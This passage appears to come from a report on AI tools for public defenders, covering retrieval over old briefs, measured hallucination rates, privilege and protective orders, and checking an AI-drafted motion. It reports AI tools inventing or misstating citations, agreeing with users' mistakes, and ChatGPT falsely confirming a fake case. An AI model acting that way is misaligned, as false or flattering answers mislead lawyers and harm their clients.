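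The strictest design returns documents and writes no answer, so it cannot invent or misstate anything. In the California example, the defender would open *Lopez*, read on, and learn that the court had abandoned the old rule. But the search can still miss *Lopez*, and the defender has to do the reading that a written answer was supposed to save.

### New Jersey's choice of search

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender tried AI-written answers before it settled on search. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents its user supplies. It answered from a small set of relevant briefs, and 66% of its answers had problems. Some contained invented citations or cited the wrong source. Others missed an important legal distinction, or were incomplete,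 wordy or off topic.

The 66% figure counts rambling answers as well as false ones, and the paper does not separate them, so it is not a hallucination rate. A newer version of NotebookLM might also do better. Still, a defender could not have known in advance which third of the answers were sound and would have had to check them all.

The office also considered a search of all state and federal case law, but decided against it because the results would not show whether a case was still good law. Stammbach and colleagues cite an estimate that appeal courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Commercial database providers sell warnings about such cases, but detecting them automatically is an unsolved research problem.

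Defenders in the office already asked colleagues for old briefs when they took on an unfamiliar kind of case. The researchers built a search tool, the OPD Resource Library, around that practice. It covers 2,896 appeal briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives, split into about 140,000 paragraphs. A defender types in a query and by default gets five paragraphs, each with details such as the title and filing date of its source. Stammbach and Henderson report that the tool now runs on the state's own computer systems, which helps with confidentiality.

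The library uses a language model to summarise the legal issue and the facts behind each result. The summary stays hidden until the defender opens it, appears under a bold warning that it may be wrong, and cannot be copied and pasted. These precautions make it harder for a false summary to end up in a motion, but they do not help if the summary leads a defender to skip the right brief.

In three rounds of testing, experienced defenders submitted 194 queries and rated most of the paragraphs returned. They judged 66% of the rated paragraphs relevant. Irrelevant paragraphs are usually easier to catch than NotebookLM's errors, though this result may not sound much better than NotebookLM's. A defender can usually dismiss an irrelevant paragraph after a few seconds' reading, whereas a false sentence in a fluent answer may take an hour to find, or go unnoticed.

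Short queries in the style of older databases caused the most trouble, with 38% producing unhelpful results. For example, a search for "reverse 404b" returned only material on the usual use of Rule 404(b), in which a prosecutor offers a defendant's past acts as evidence of guilt. In the reverse version, the defence uses someone else's past acts to suggest that the client is innocent. The two sound alike, and the embedding model did not capture the difference that matters most to a defender.

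The office's own data are confidential, so the researchers built a public test set from 170 of the defenders' queries and 856 public documents. For each query, software picked 110 to 160 candidate paragraphs and AI models narrowed them down. The researchers then read up to seven of the best for each query and marked 543 paragraphs as relevant in total. They used both collections to compare embedding models on recall at 5.

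| Embedding model | Office's collection | Public collection |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| E5-large-v2 | 29.6% | 27.4% |
| E5-large-v2, with further training and expanded queries | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 40.2% | 37.1% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 51.9% | 31.3% |

NV-Embed's score of 51.9% is inflated because the first version of the library used that model to choose its results, so the paragraphs defenders rated were ones the model had already found. The best score on the public collection, 37.1%, means nearly two-thirds of the known relevant paragraphs were missing from the first five results. Such results may satisfy a defender who needs one good brief to start from, but they are a poor basis for concluding that no contrary authority exists.

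These scores are approximate because the test set records only the relevant paragraphs that the researchers happened to read. People also disagree about what is relevant. When another annotator with law school experience judged 100 pairs of queries and paragraphs, agreement with the research team was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Further training the search model on bar exam questions lowered its average recall on the defenders' queries, and training it on passages that judges quote from earlier cases lowered recall much more. Exam questions are long stories that end with a clear legal issue, while a defender may type only "803(c)(27)", the number of an evidence rule. The improvement in the table came from training on artificial queries that imitated the defenders' own, and from having a language model expand each query with the legal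 issue and rule behind it. A reranker trained on the defenders' ratings judged relevance correctly for 85% of the paragraphs in a held-out test, compared with 67% if every paragraph had been treated as relevant.

All this evidence comes from one office in one state, and recall does not measure whether defenders wrote better motions. Stammbach and Henderson give no figures for time saved, though Jennifer Sellitti, a New Jersey public defender, told them that defenders now have more time to sit with clients.

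### Measured error rates of legal research tools

The best-known measurements of commercial tools are now more than two years old. Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions on American law, registered them publicly in advance and ran them between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search step.

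The study's definition of hallucination covers any answer that makes a false statement or cites a source for something the source does not support, so it includes mischaracterised authority as well as invented law. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, including points on which courts disagree and cases that later courts had overruled. The results disproved the claim that RAG had solved the problem, but an office can't infer from them how often a tool will answer a routine question wrongly.

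The researchers compared the sources each tool found with the answer it wrote, and worked out the likely causes of the errors. A wrong answer could have more than one cause.

| Share of hallucinated answers with each cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
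| Faulty reasoning from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Westlaw's larger problem was in writing the answer. Its tool often had useful sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them, which a tighter source restriction would do little to fix.

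Both companies have since replaced these products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* dates Lexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel to August 2025. Outside tests of the replacements are hard to find, partly because the companies have avoided them. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part in an October 2025 comparison by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. A third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication. LexisNexis had also withdrawn Lexis+ AI from parts of an earlier Vals comparison, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

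The October comparison in Vals AI's *Industry Reports* tested three smaller legal products, ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law, of the kinds that come up in private practice. The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers. The legal products scored 76% for the quality of the authorities they cited, and ChatGPT scored 70%. Access to a specialised legal collection therefore seems to have improved the citations more than the answers. Scores fell by 11 points on questions that covered several states, which is a concern for a defender who wants to know how every state treats an insanity defence.

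On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a later and harder test that includes criminal law, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77% under strict marking. Four other recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, are within one percentage point of it. An answer can fail strict marking because it leaves something out, so the other 44% are not all hallucinations. Another language model marks the answers. The questions and marking differ from those in the 2024 and 2025 tests, so the three sets of results cannot show whether the tools have improved.

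For *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight RAG systems from two search methods and four language models, and asked them about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The models were not the newest and none of the questions concerned criminal law, so the range is at best a rough guide for defence work.

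The study's most useful result is that small error rates per claim add up over a long answer. The system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 got only 1.5% of its individual claims about data protection wrong, but 20% of its answers, which averaged about 18 claims, contained an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 18 claims is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%. A very accurate tool can therefore still give a lawyer a flawed answer every day, especially if its answers are long.

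The choice of search method also mattered, though neither method was always better. With GPT-5, replacing keyword search with an embedding model raised the share of flawed answers on data protection from 20% to 36%, but with GPT-4 the same change lowered it from 31% to 20%. An office therefore can't judge a tool's error rate by its model alone.

### The cost of narrow sources

A narrow collection may not contain the answer. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, and did not search cases or statutes directly. It refused to answer, failed to address the question or gave no supporting source on 62% of the Stanford questions. One New Jersey defender asked whether any published opinion in the state had dealt with *Counterman v. Colorado*, a U.S. Supreme Court case. Answering that requires a search of every published New Jersey opinion, not a collection of the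 office's briefs. An empty result from the briefs means only that the office has not written about the point.

Collections also become outdated. Another New Jersey query asked whether *State v. Pena-Flores* was still good law. The state's Supreme Court abandoned that decision's test for car searches without a warrant in 2015, but a 2012 brief would still rely on it. Of the relevant passages in the office's collection with a known date, 72% came from 2019 or earlier. Much of the law in them will not have changed, but the search ranks passages by their resemblance to the query, so an obsolete passage can still rank highly. Brazil's judicial council tells courts that use RAG to attend to the quality, origin and currency of their collections, which is sensible advice for a defender's office too.

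Old briefs can also spread mistakes. If an experienced defender misread a case in a 2018 brief, a search tool may offer that passage to everyone who asks about the subject, and each new brief that copies it becomes another apparently independent source. The same process can also make the office more consistent and spread its winning arguments, which Stammbach and colleagues see as an advantage. A brief is also one side's argument, written to put the law in the best light for a client, and its filing does not show that the court agreed.

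New Jersey's library includes alerts about overturned cases, which partly address the problem of outdated briefs. An alert helps only if the defender sees it, and briefs may fill all five results. Attaching the warning to every affected brief would be safer, but someone in an already overstretched office would have to do it each time the law changed.

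## Limits on where client information may go

A source restriction controls what an AI tool reads before it answers, but not where the lawyer's question and documents go. Offices and courts therefore also limit what client information may leave the office and who may receive it.

### Confidentiality, privilege and work product

The duty of confidentiality is a rule of professional conduct. In the United States it covers everything a lawyer learns in representing a client, including facts from a neighbour or the police. The lawyer may not reveal any of it without the client's consent unless an exception applies, such as when the defence requires the disclosure. A breach can lead to discipline, but the duty alone does not entitle the lawyer to defy a court order for a document.

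Attorney–client privilege entitles the lawyer to refuse to disclose information, but it covers much less than the duty of confidentiality. The federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) gave the usual test in *United States v. Heppner*. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must intend to keep it confidential and do so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. Courts read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case. Sharing the communication with an outsider usually ends the privilege.

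Work-product protection covers material that a lawyer or the lawyer's agent prepares for litigation, such as interview notes or a draft motion. It is harder to lose than privilege. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) explained that people typically waive it by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent much more likely to get it.

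Suppose a client tells a defender, "I was at my sister's flat on the night of the burglary." The defender phones the sister, then writes a memo on how well she would stand up to cross-examination. The client's statement is privileged and the memo is work product. The sister's address, which the defender found in a police report, is only confidential. If the defender uploads the whole file to a chatbot, a court could treat each part differently.

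### A case file's route through a hosted service

When the defender uploads the file, the computer encrypts it and sends it to the provider. In an ordinary hosted service, the provider's computers must decrypt the text before a model can process it. The tool's supplier may also pass the text to another company. Cheong and colleagues point out that some legal products depend on models hosted by corporations such as Microsoft or OpenAI, so a supplier's promise of a closed system may not cover every company that handles the text.

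The service then returns its summary and usually keeps a log of the request and the answer, for instance to show the user past conversations or to investigate faults. Copies may stay in backups after the user deletes the conversation. Depending on the terms, the provider may also use the text to train later models. Models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them, and the provider cannot easily remove one client's information from a trained model. A subpoena or search warrant may reach anything the provider still holds.

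| Safeguard | Where it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Before upload, when staff remove names and other details | The remaining facts may still identify the client |
| Access controls | Before upload and in storage, by limiting which people and programs can open a file | Anyone with permission can still send the file elsewhere |
| Approved tool | At the choice of where to send the file | The office depends heavily on the supplier's promises |
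| Contract terms | After the file arrives, by limiting logging, retention, training and disclosure | The office cannot see inside the provider's systems |
| Locally run model | In place of the upload | The office must protect its own machines |

Redaction works best on short text. A defender can replace a client's name in a paragraph, but someone has to listen to a jail call to find the names in it, which defeats the purpose of automatic transcription. Redaction can also remove details the analysis needs, since a model cannot match a bank transfer to a text message if both dates are missing.

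Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan*, an employment case in Colorado, sets useful contract terms. The parties may give confidential material to an AI provider only if its contract forbids it to train on their inputs or to disclose them to others, except where the service requires disclosure. Any company that receives the inputs under this exception must accept equally strict duties. The provider must delete the material on request, and the party using the tool must keep written proof of these terms. The order still lets a provider store inputs for purposes other than training until someone asks for them to be deleted, and a contract cannot override a valid subpoena.

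An approved tool is one that an office has cleared for client information, ideally after checking terms like these. The defenders whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed said they would never put identifying details into anything that had not been cleared this way. One wanted a "closed universe" that could safely take as much information as possible. However, Cheong and colleagues found no public tests that an office could use to check whether a supplier keeps its confidentiality promises. Private lawyers who take appointed cases have more freedom to choose but have no office to vet products for them.

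### Protective orders

A protective order is a court order or agreement that limits how people who receive sensitive evidence may share or process it. The Princeton interviewees described agreements that ban sharing evidence outside the office and separately ban AI. A model running on the defender's own computer would satisfy the sharing ban but could still break the AI ban, which rules out even software that only transcribes speech.

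In return, the defence gets names and account numbers that prosecutors might otherwise black out. But it can lose a great deal of time. Listening to 40 hours of jail calls at normal speed takes longer than the 35 hours that the national panel of defence lawyers allowed for an entire low-grade felony case. The prosecutor can transcribe the same calls and search them for a name in seconds. A defender who is still listening when a plea offer expires has to advise the client without knowing what is in the remaining calls.

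Protective orders tend to produce this imbalance because they restrict whoever receives the evidence, and the prosecution already has it. Even an order that restricts both sides may not correct the imbalance. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a federal trademark dispute between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer. An interim order in October 2026 stopped each side from giving AI tools access to the other's confidential information. In a criminal case, a rule like that would still let prosecutors run software on their own files.

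The same dispute shows how easily a person can break such an order. Tillman had agreed to certify safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's confidential material to an AI tool. He kept the files on his own hard drive and argued that he had uploaded nothing, but he had given Codex, an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to the folder. On 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

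Tillman also said he could erase his own copies but could not certify what happened in the provider's backups. A defender using a hosted service would have the same problem. The ruling also matters for access controls. An office that lets an agent open a shared drive should keep restricted discovery somewhere else, since the agent may read it while doing another task.

Courts can write narrower orders. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey of the rulings by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes one from *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, another civil case in Kansas. The court barred the parties from putting even non-confidential discovery into open AI tools but allowed closed, secure ones. One reason was that data is practically impossible to retrieve once a company has trained a model on it. That reason does not apply to a transcription program that runs offline and keeps no data,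 so a defender has a good argument for an exception. Prosecutors may answer that leaking an informant's name can get someone killed, which is a stronger reason for caution than anything in a trademark case. But that danger supports strict control of the machine more than a ban on transcription.

Conditions can limit people with little money almost as much as bans do. Judge Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the *Morgan* terms rule out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools, and asked how people who cannot afford better ones will keep up. Appointed lawyers without a software budget have much the same problem. The judge also cautioned the parties against marking too much material confidential.

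### Whether AI conversations are privileged

*Heppner* concerned a defendant's own use of a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on the defence he might offer. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, searched his home and seized material including about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

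Judge Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not communications between lawyer and client. They were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. The judge found the purpose of the exchanges harder to assess, since Heppner wanted material to discuss with his lawyers. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, and giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

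Work-product protection also failed, because the lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Heppner also relied on a federal rule that shields a defendant's own defence documents from pretrial discovery. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized the papers under a warrant. The rule might still help a defendant whose chats the prosecution requests through discovery.

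In a footnote that should worry defenders more than the main ruling, Rakoff held that Heppner waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A client who pastes a defender's letter into a chatbot to have it explained could therefore lose the privilege in the advice. Defenders would do well to warn clients about this at the first meeting, before they ask a chatbot about the case.

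Judges in several civil cases have protected people's AI conversations, though as work product and not as privileged communications.

| Ruling | Who used the AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, federal court in California, August 2024 | Lawyers | Work-product protection for their prompts |
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court in New York, February 2026 | Criminal defendant, without the lawyers' direction | No protection |
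| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February 2026 | Employment plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March 2026 | Employment plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection, but not for the tool's name |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June 2026 | Representative of a company that had lawyers | Work-product protection for most of the chats |
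| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June 2026 | Civil defendant without a lawyer | Work-product protection, and no subpoena to OpenAI |

Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that the *Warner* judge reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so typing into one discloses nothing to an opponent. Dominguez Braswell added that most electronic communication passes through some company's computers, and that people do not give up all privacy by using Gmail. For consumer chatbots, this is close to the opposite of Rakoff's view of confidentiality.

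Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons why *Heppner* did not control *Morgan*. First, the federal civil rules expressly protect material prepared by a party, whereas *Heppner* was a criminal case. Second, a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate, so the party's work and the advocate's work are the same. The second reason cannot explain *Tate*, where the company had lawyers. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result in *Tate* to a Texas rule that covers material prepared "by or for a party". The *Tate* judge still ordered the company to hand over some pages and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT.

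A public defender's client therefore cannot count on the civil rulings. *Heppner* is the only criminal case among these decisions, and its facts match those of a represented client who consults a chatbot at home. The law is less clear for defendants still waiting for a lawyer, like those in Oregon. They have no lawyer to direct their work, so the reasoning in *Morgan* fits them better, but it rests on a civil rule that does not apply to them. All these decisions come from trial-level judges and do not bind other courts. Baker Donelson found no appeal court ruling on the subject when it surveyed the first eight or so decisions.

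Lawyers who use AI for their own work are in a stronger position. The *Tremblay* court, quoted in Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026), held that lawyers' prompts contain their "mental impressions and opinions". Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) concludes that these prompts and their answers probably receive the near-absolute protection that courts give to a lawyer's opinions. Rakoff also left room for protecting a client who uses AI at a lawyer's request, writing that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent. This was a passing remark, and a lawyer's instruction would not change the privacy policy that had made Heppner's exchanges non-confidential.

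The choice of tool therefore also matters for lawyers. Spencer Fane notes in *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* that confidentiality is harder to argue when default settings let a provider retain, review or train on prompts than when a business contract forbids these uses. Cohen, in *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?*, warns that a careless lawyer could lose both the criminal case and a malpractice suit. Expert witnesses need separate instructions. In a civil case against Shell, a court ordered production of an expert's AI prompts because they were part of the expert's method, according to Baker Donelson.

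Even if work-product protection keeps the prosecution from seeing a defender's prompt, the defender may still have breached the duty of confidentiality, or a protective order, by sending it.

### Chile's ethics code for public defence

Chile's public defence service, the Defensoría Penal Pública, adopted a new ethics code in August 2026 (*Aprueba Código Deontológico para la Defensa Penal Pública*, 2026). The code replaced one from 2010 and binds the service's own defenders and the private lawyers it hires by public tender.

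Under Article 11, defenders may not reveal information about the client, the case or the defence strategy, whatever medium holds it, and they must keep it safe. The duty extends to the defender's team and to anyone whose work gives them access to the information, which could plausibly include an outside technology supplier. Under Article 12, the duty continues after the case ends and the client dies.

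Professional secrecy, which serves many of the same purposes as privilege in Chile, lets defenders refuse to testify about confidential matters. They must take reasonable steps to challenge an order to testify about them. Article 16 extends this protection to orders to seize or hand over documents in electronic or any other form. It also covers confidential material that the defender produces and that the defender, the client or the defender's team holds. That list of holders does not include an AI company that stores the material on its server. A defender could argue that the broad wording on electronic documents still protects a file stored there, but a Chilean court would have to decide.

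Article 17 permits disclosure with the client's express, specific and informed approval, which the defender must record. It also permits disclosures that the work of defence implicitly authorises, and gives examples such as information for a hearing or an appeal. Sending a file to a chatbot for a summary does not fit these examples well. Under every exception, the disclosure must also be strictly necessary, reveal as little as possible and have no practicable alternative that would harm the client less. A defender who could have read the file, or used a local model, would have trouble showing that sending it to a public chatbot met that standard.

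The later articles contain no rule on AI, and those closest to the subject deal with ordinary digital records. Article 24 calls for restricted access, separate teams and a written record when a manageable conflict arises over a former client. Article 33 requires defenders to keep complete case records in the institution's computer systems. Under Article 34, they should generally not take custody of devices or digital records that may be evidence. Article 35 makes the defender responsible for the confidentiality of information given to a defence expert, and this provision would be a natural model for a rule on AI suppliers.

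The service could add such a rule without rewriting the code, because the resolution treats the service's internal manuals and instructions as part of defenders' ethical duties. Chile's courts already have a more specific instruction. In August 2026 the president of the Supreme Court told appeal courts that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only authorised platform, according to Cooperativa's *Poder Judicial asume, con "máxima cautela", el uso de la inteligenica artificial* (2026).

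### Hosted services and local models

A local model runs on a computer that the defender or the office controls. Cheong and colleagues favour this approach, using open models that anyone can download. If the software works offline, no provider receives the evidence, trains on it or holds a copy that someone could subpoena.

An office that runs a model locally still has to protect the computer. The government got Heppner's documents by searching his home, and running the model locally would not have prevented that. A thief can steal a laptop, and a small office may be slower than a large provider to fix a security flaw, but a provider that holds files from many offices is a more attractive target. A local model is probably safer for an office with competent technical staff, while a hosted service with good contract terms may be better for an appointed lawyer with an old, unencrypted laptop.

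Local models have upfront hardware costs, especially for graphics processors, but avoid subscription fees. Suppose a server costs $24,000 and a hosted tool costs $100 a month for each of 20 lawyers. The server would pay for itself in a year if it needed no maintenance, but a technician's salary could easily exceed the subscription fees. Cheong and colleagues therefore want states to pool resources for defenders. They also note that recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 can run on common laptops, which would suit lawyers who work alone.

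There is little evidence on how well local models would handle defenders' work. The paper argues that the tasks defenders most want help with, such as sorting documents and extracting facts, do not require the most advanced models. It cites research in which local models came close to human accuracy at identifying substance problems in child welfare investigations. That research covered one kind of written record, whereas a defender may have a dozen body-camera recordings with people talking over each other. An office would need to compare local and hosted tools on its own recordings, because a tool that keeps the transcript private may still miss the client's request for a lawyer.

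The best choice may depend on the task. A general question about the law on car searches reveals little if the defender leaves out the client's facts, so a hosted research tool is reasonable. A local model makes the most sense for jail calls, medical records and notes on strategy. A state-run server, like the one that hosts New Jersey's library of briefs, could spread the cost across many defenders. But the state's technicians may also work for prosecutors, so the defender's office would need to control who can open its files and logs.

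## The required check by a lawyer

Source restrictions and approved tools reduce errors and leaks, but a defender still has to check whether the draft is correct. This is the purpose of professional validation, in which a qualified lawyer compares the output with its sources, corrects it, and then takes the same responsibility for it as for work done without AI.

The lawyer who checks the output is normally the one who represents the client. A paralegal can pull the cases and an investigator can watch the footage, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result. The check has to come before anyone relies on the output, which is often well before a filing. For example, the lawyer must check a summary of discovery before using it to advise the client on a plea offer.

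The lawyer also has to check the draft against a source other than the tool that wrote it, such as the court's opinion, the recording or the client. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT wrongly replied that it was.

### The written rules

The main American text is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body of lawyers, issued in July 2024. It applies the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is stricter about court papers, requiring the lawyer to review the analysis and citations before filing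 and correct any errors, including false statements and failures to cite controlling law.

*ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Katten, notes that ABA formal opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may take another approach. The Model Rules themselves bind lawyers only where a state has adopted its own version. A defender who files an unread AI draft therefore risks discipline for breaching the state's rule on competence or candour, and a disciplinary body may look to Opinion 512 to interpret that rule.

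State bodies have added their own guidance. On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One guideline covers "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work", and others cover client authority, summaries of conversations, junior lawyers and AI agents that can act alone. These guidelines are also not binding, since the courts make New York's conduct rules. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a committee of the separate New York City Bar has called for something firmer, a national framework within the Model Rules, arguing that AI tools "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment".

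Colombia's Defensoría del Pueblo, the national human rights ombudsman, also runs the public defence service. In September 2026 it presented an ethical guide to AI written specifically for public defenders. Radio Santa Fe's *Defensoría presenta guía sobre el uso ético de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the guide requires any use of AI in defence work to be accompanied by human supervision, "verificación de la información" (checking the information), data protection, traceability and steps against bias and error. Under the guide, final responsibility always rests with the person conducting the defence.

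The Colombian wording is broader than the ABA's because it requires verification for every use, with no exception for reliable tools or minor tasks. Its legal force is less clear. The Defensoría presents the guide as a tool that "orienta" (orients) defenders, which suggests that it is advisory, but the requirement itself is worded as an obligation.

In Chile, the public defence service and the Supreme Court both took positions on AI in October 2026, according to Cooperativa's *La IA obliga a órganos judiciales a ajustar sus políticas de trabajo* (2026). A dispute over AI in the Santiago appeal court had drawn attention to the subject earlier that month. Under the defence service's ethics code, an internal instruction to verify AI output would bind defenders, but a public statement would not. Vega (2026), in *La IA ya entró a los estudios de abogados*, reports that Chile's bar association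 has also produced a guide and that several private firms have internal rules.

American defender offices can set rules for their own staff, and managers can enforce them even where the bar's guidance is only advice. One defender told Cheong and colleagues about a rule to avoid AI outside Lexis and Westlaw. That rule restricts the choice of tool but leaves open how anyone should check the answer. This is not enough, because the false quotations in the *Farris* brief came from a Westlaw product.

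The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix J* (2026), written by an American task force for criminal justice agencies, is a fuller model for an office policy. It recommends that the responsible professional substantively review all AI-generated content in official work. Staff should be able to identify that they used AI, why they used it, what kind of review followed and who did it. The policy should also list forbidden uses, such as recommendations about a person's liberty, and require disclosure where AI wrote the content.

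| Text | Words on checking | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512, United States | "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" | Persuasive |
| New York State Bar Association guidelines | "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work" | Guidance |
| Defensoría del Pueblo guide, Colombia | "verificación de la información" | Presented as guidance |
| Defensoría Penal Pública ethics code, Chile | No rule specific to AI | Binding |
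| Council on Criminal Justice appendix, United States | "substantively reviewed by the responsible professional" | Recommendation |

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act sets binding, detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The person must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

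These duties do not apply to a defence lawyer's ordinary research or drafting tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses in the justice system covers AI meant to be used by "a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A defender acts for the client, even when the state pays. A research product could therefore be high-risk if sold to judges but not if sold to legal aid lawyers.

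Some prosecution tools do come within the Act. Another entry on the list covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to assess the reliability of evidence, and the Act's definition of those authorities includes public bodies that prosecute crimes. The accused may therefore be protected by oversight duties on the prosecution's software but not on their own lawyer's, where any such duties have to come from national professional rules.

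The duties for these listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, so they do not yet apply even to judges' tools.

### Checking one motion

Suppose a model drafts a motion to exclude the drugs in the Bellevue case, where an officer in Washington State reported smelling marijuana after a traffic stop and searched the car without a warrant. The draft has six citations, two pages of facts and an argument that the search violated the state constitution.

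Before reading an AI-drafted motion to suppress, the defender would do well to list what the motion has to cover: the reason for the stop, the grounds for the search, and each exception to the warrant requirement that the prosecutor might invoke. This takes a few minutes and helps the defender notice what the draft leaves out.

The defender next opens each citation in a legal database, confirms that the case exists and searches the opinion for any words the draft quotes. Suppose the main authority is *State v. Tibbles*, a 2010 decision of the Washington Supreme Court. In that case, a trooper stopped a driver over a defective tail light, smelled marijuana and searched the car without a warrant, so the facts look ideal.

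The draft might say that *Tibbles* held that the smell of marijuana can never justify a search. The decision rested on the state's failure to show that the trooper needed to search at once instead of getting a warrant. The defender corrects the sentence, then compares the facts again. The Bellevue driver sped up and took about five minutes to stop, and the motion needs to address the prosecutor's possible argument that this made the situation more urgent.

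To find out whether a case is still good law, the defender runs it through a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and flags those that criticise or overrule it. The defender then reads any flagged decision, since it may concern a different point. The defender also checks for changes in legislation. Washington voters legalised possession of small amounts of marijuana by adults in 2012, so the defence can now argue that the smell of marijuana is weaker evidence of a crime than it was when the trooper stopped Tibbles. A draft based on the 2010 opinion could easily miss this argument.

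The defender also searches for cases that favour the prosecution. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer must disclose controlling authority that is directly against the client if the opponent has not cited it. Checking only the six citations in the draft would not reveal a case that the draft should have cited but left out.

Each factual statement then needs a page number or a timestamp. Suppose the draft cites a moment in the body-camera video for the claim that the officer did not mention a smell until after opening the car door. The defender plays the recording from the start of the stop and finds that the sound cuts out for forty seconds before the door opens. The video supports only the narrower statement that no earlier mention is audible. If the broader claim stayed in the motion, the prosecutor would point to the gap.

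Once the facts in the draft are confirmed, the defender goes back to the list and searches the file for what the model left out. The defender can start with documents the draft never cites, such as another officer's report, the dispatch log or the inventory of seized property. For example, the second officer may have written that the driver said "go ahead" when asked about a search. Consent is an exception to the warrant requirement, so the motion could lose on that line alone. It must therefore address the statement, for instance by arguing that the driver did not agree freely.

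The defender then compares the argument with the client's account. The driver said that the drugs belonged to a friend who had borrowed the car. Calling them "the defendant's methamphetamine" in the draft would concede the point the client disputes, and the prosecutor may quote the phrase during plea negotiations. "The methamphetamine found in the car" avoids the problem without weakening the motion.

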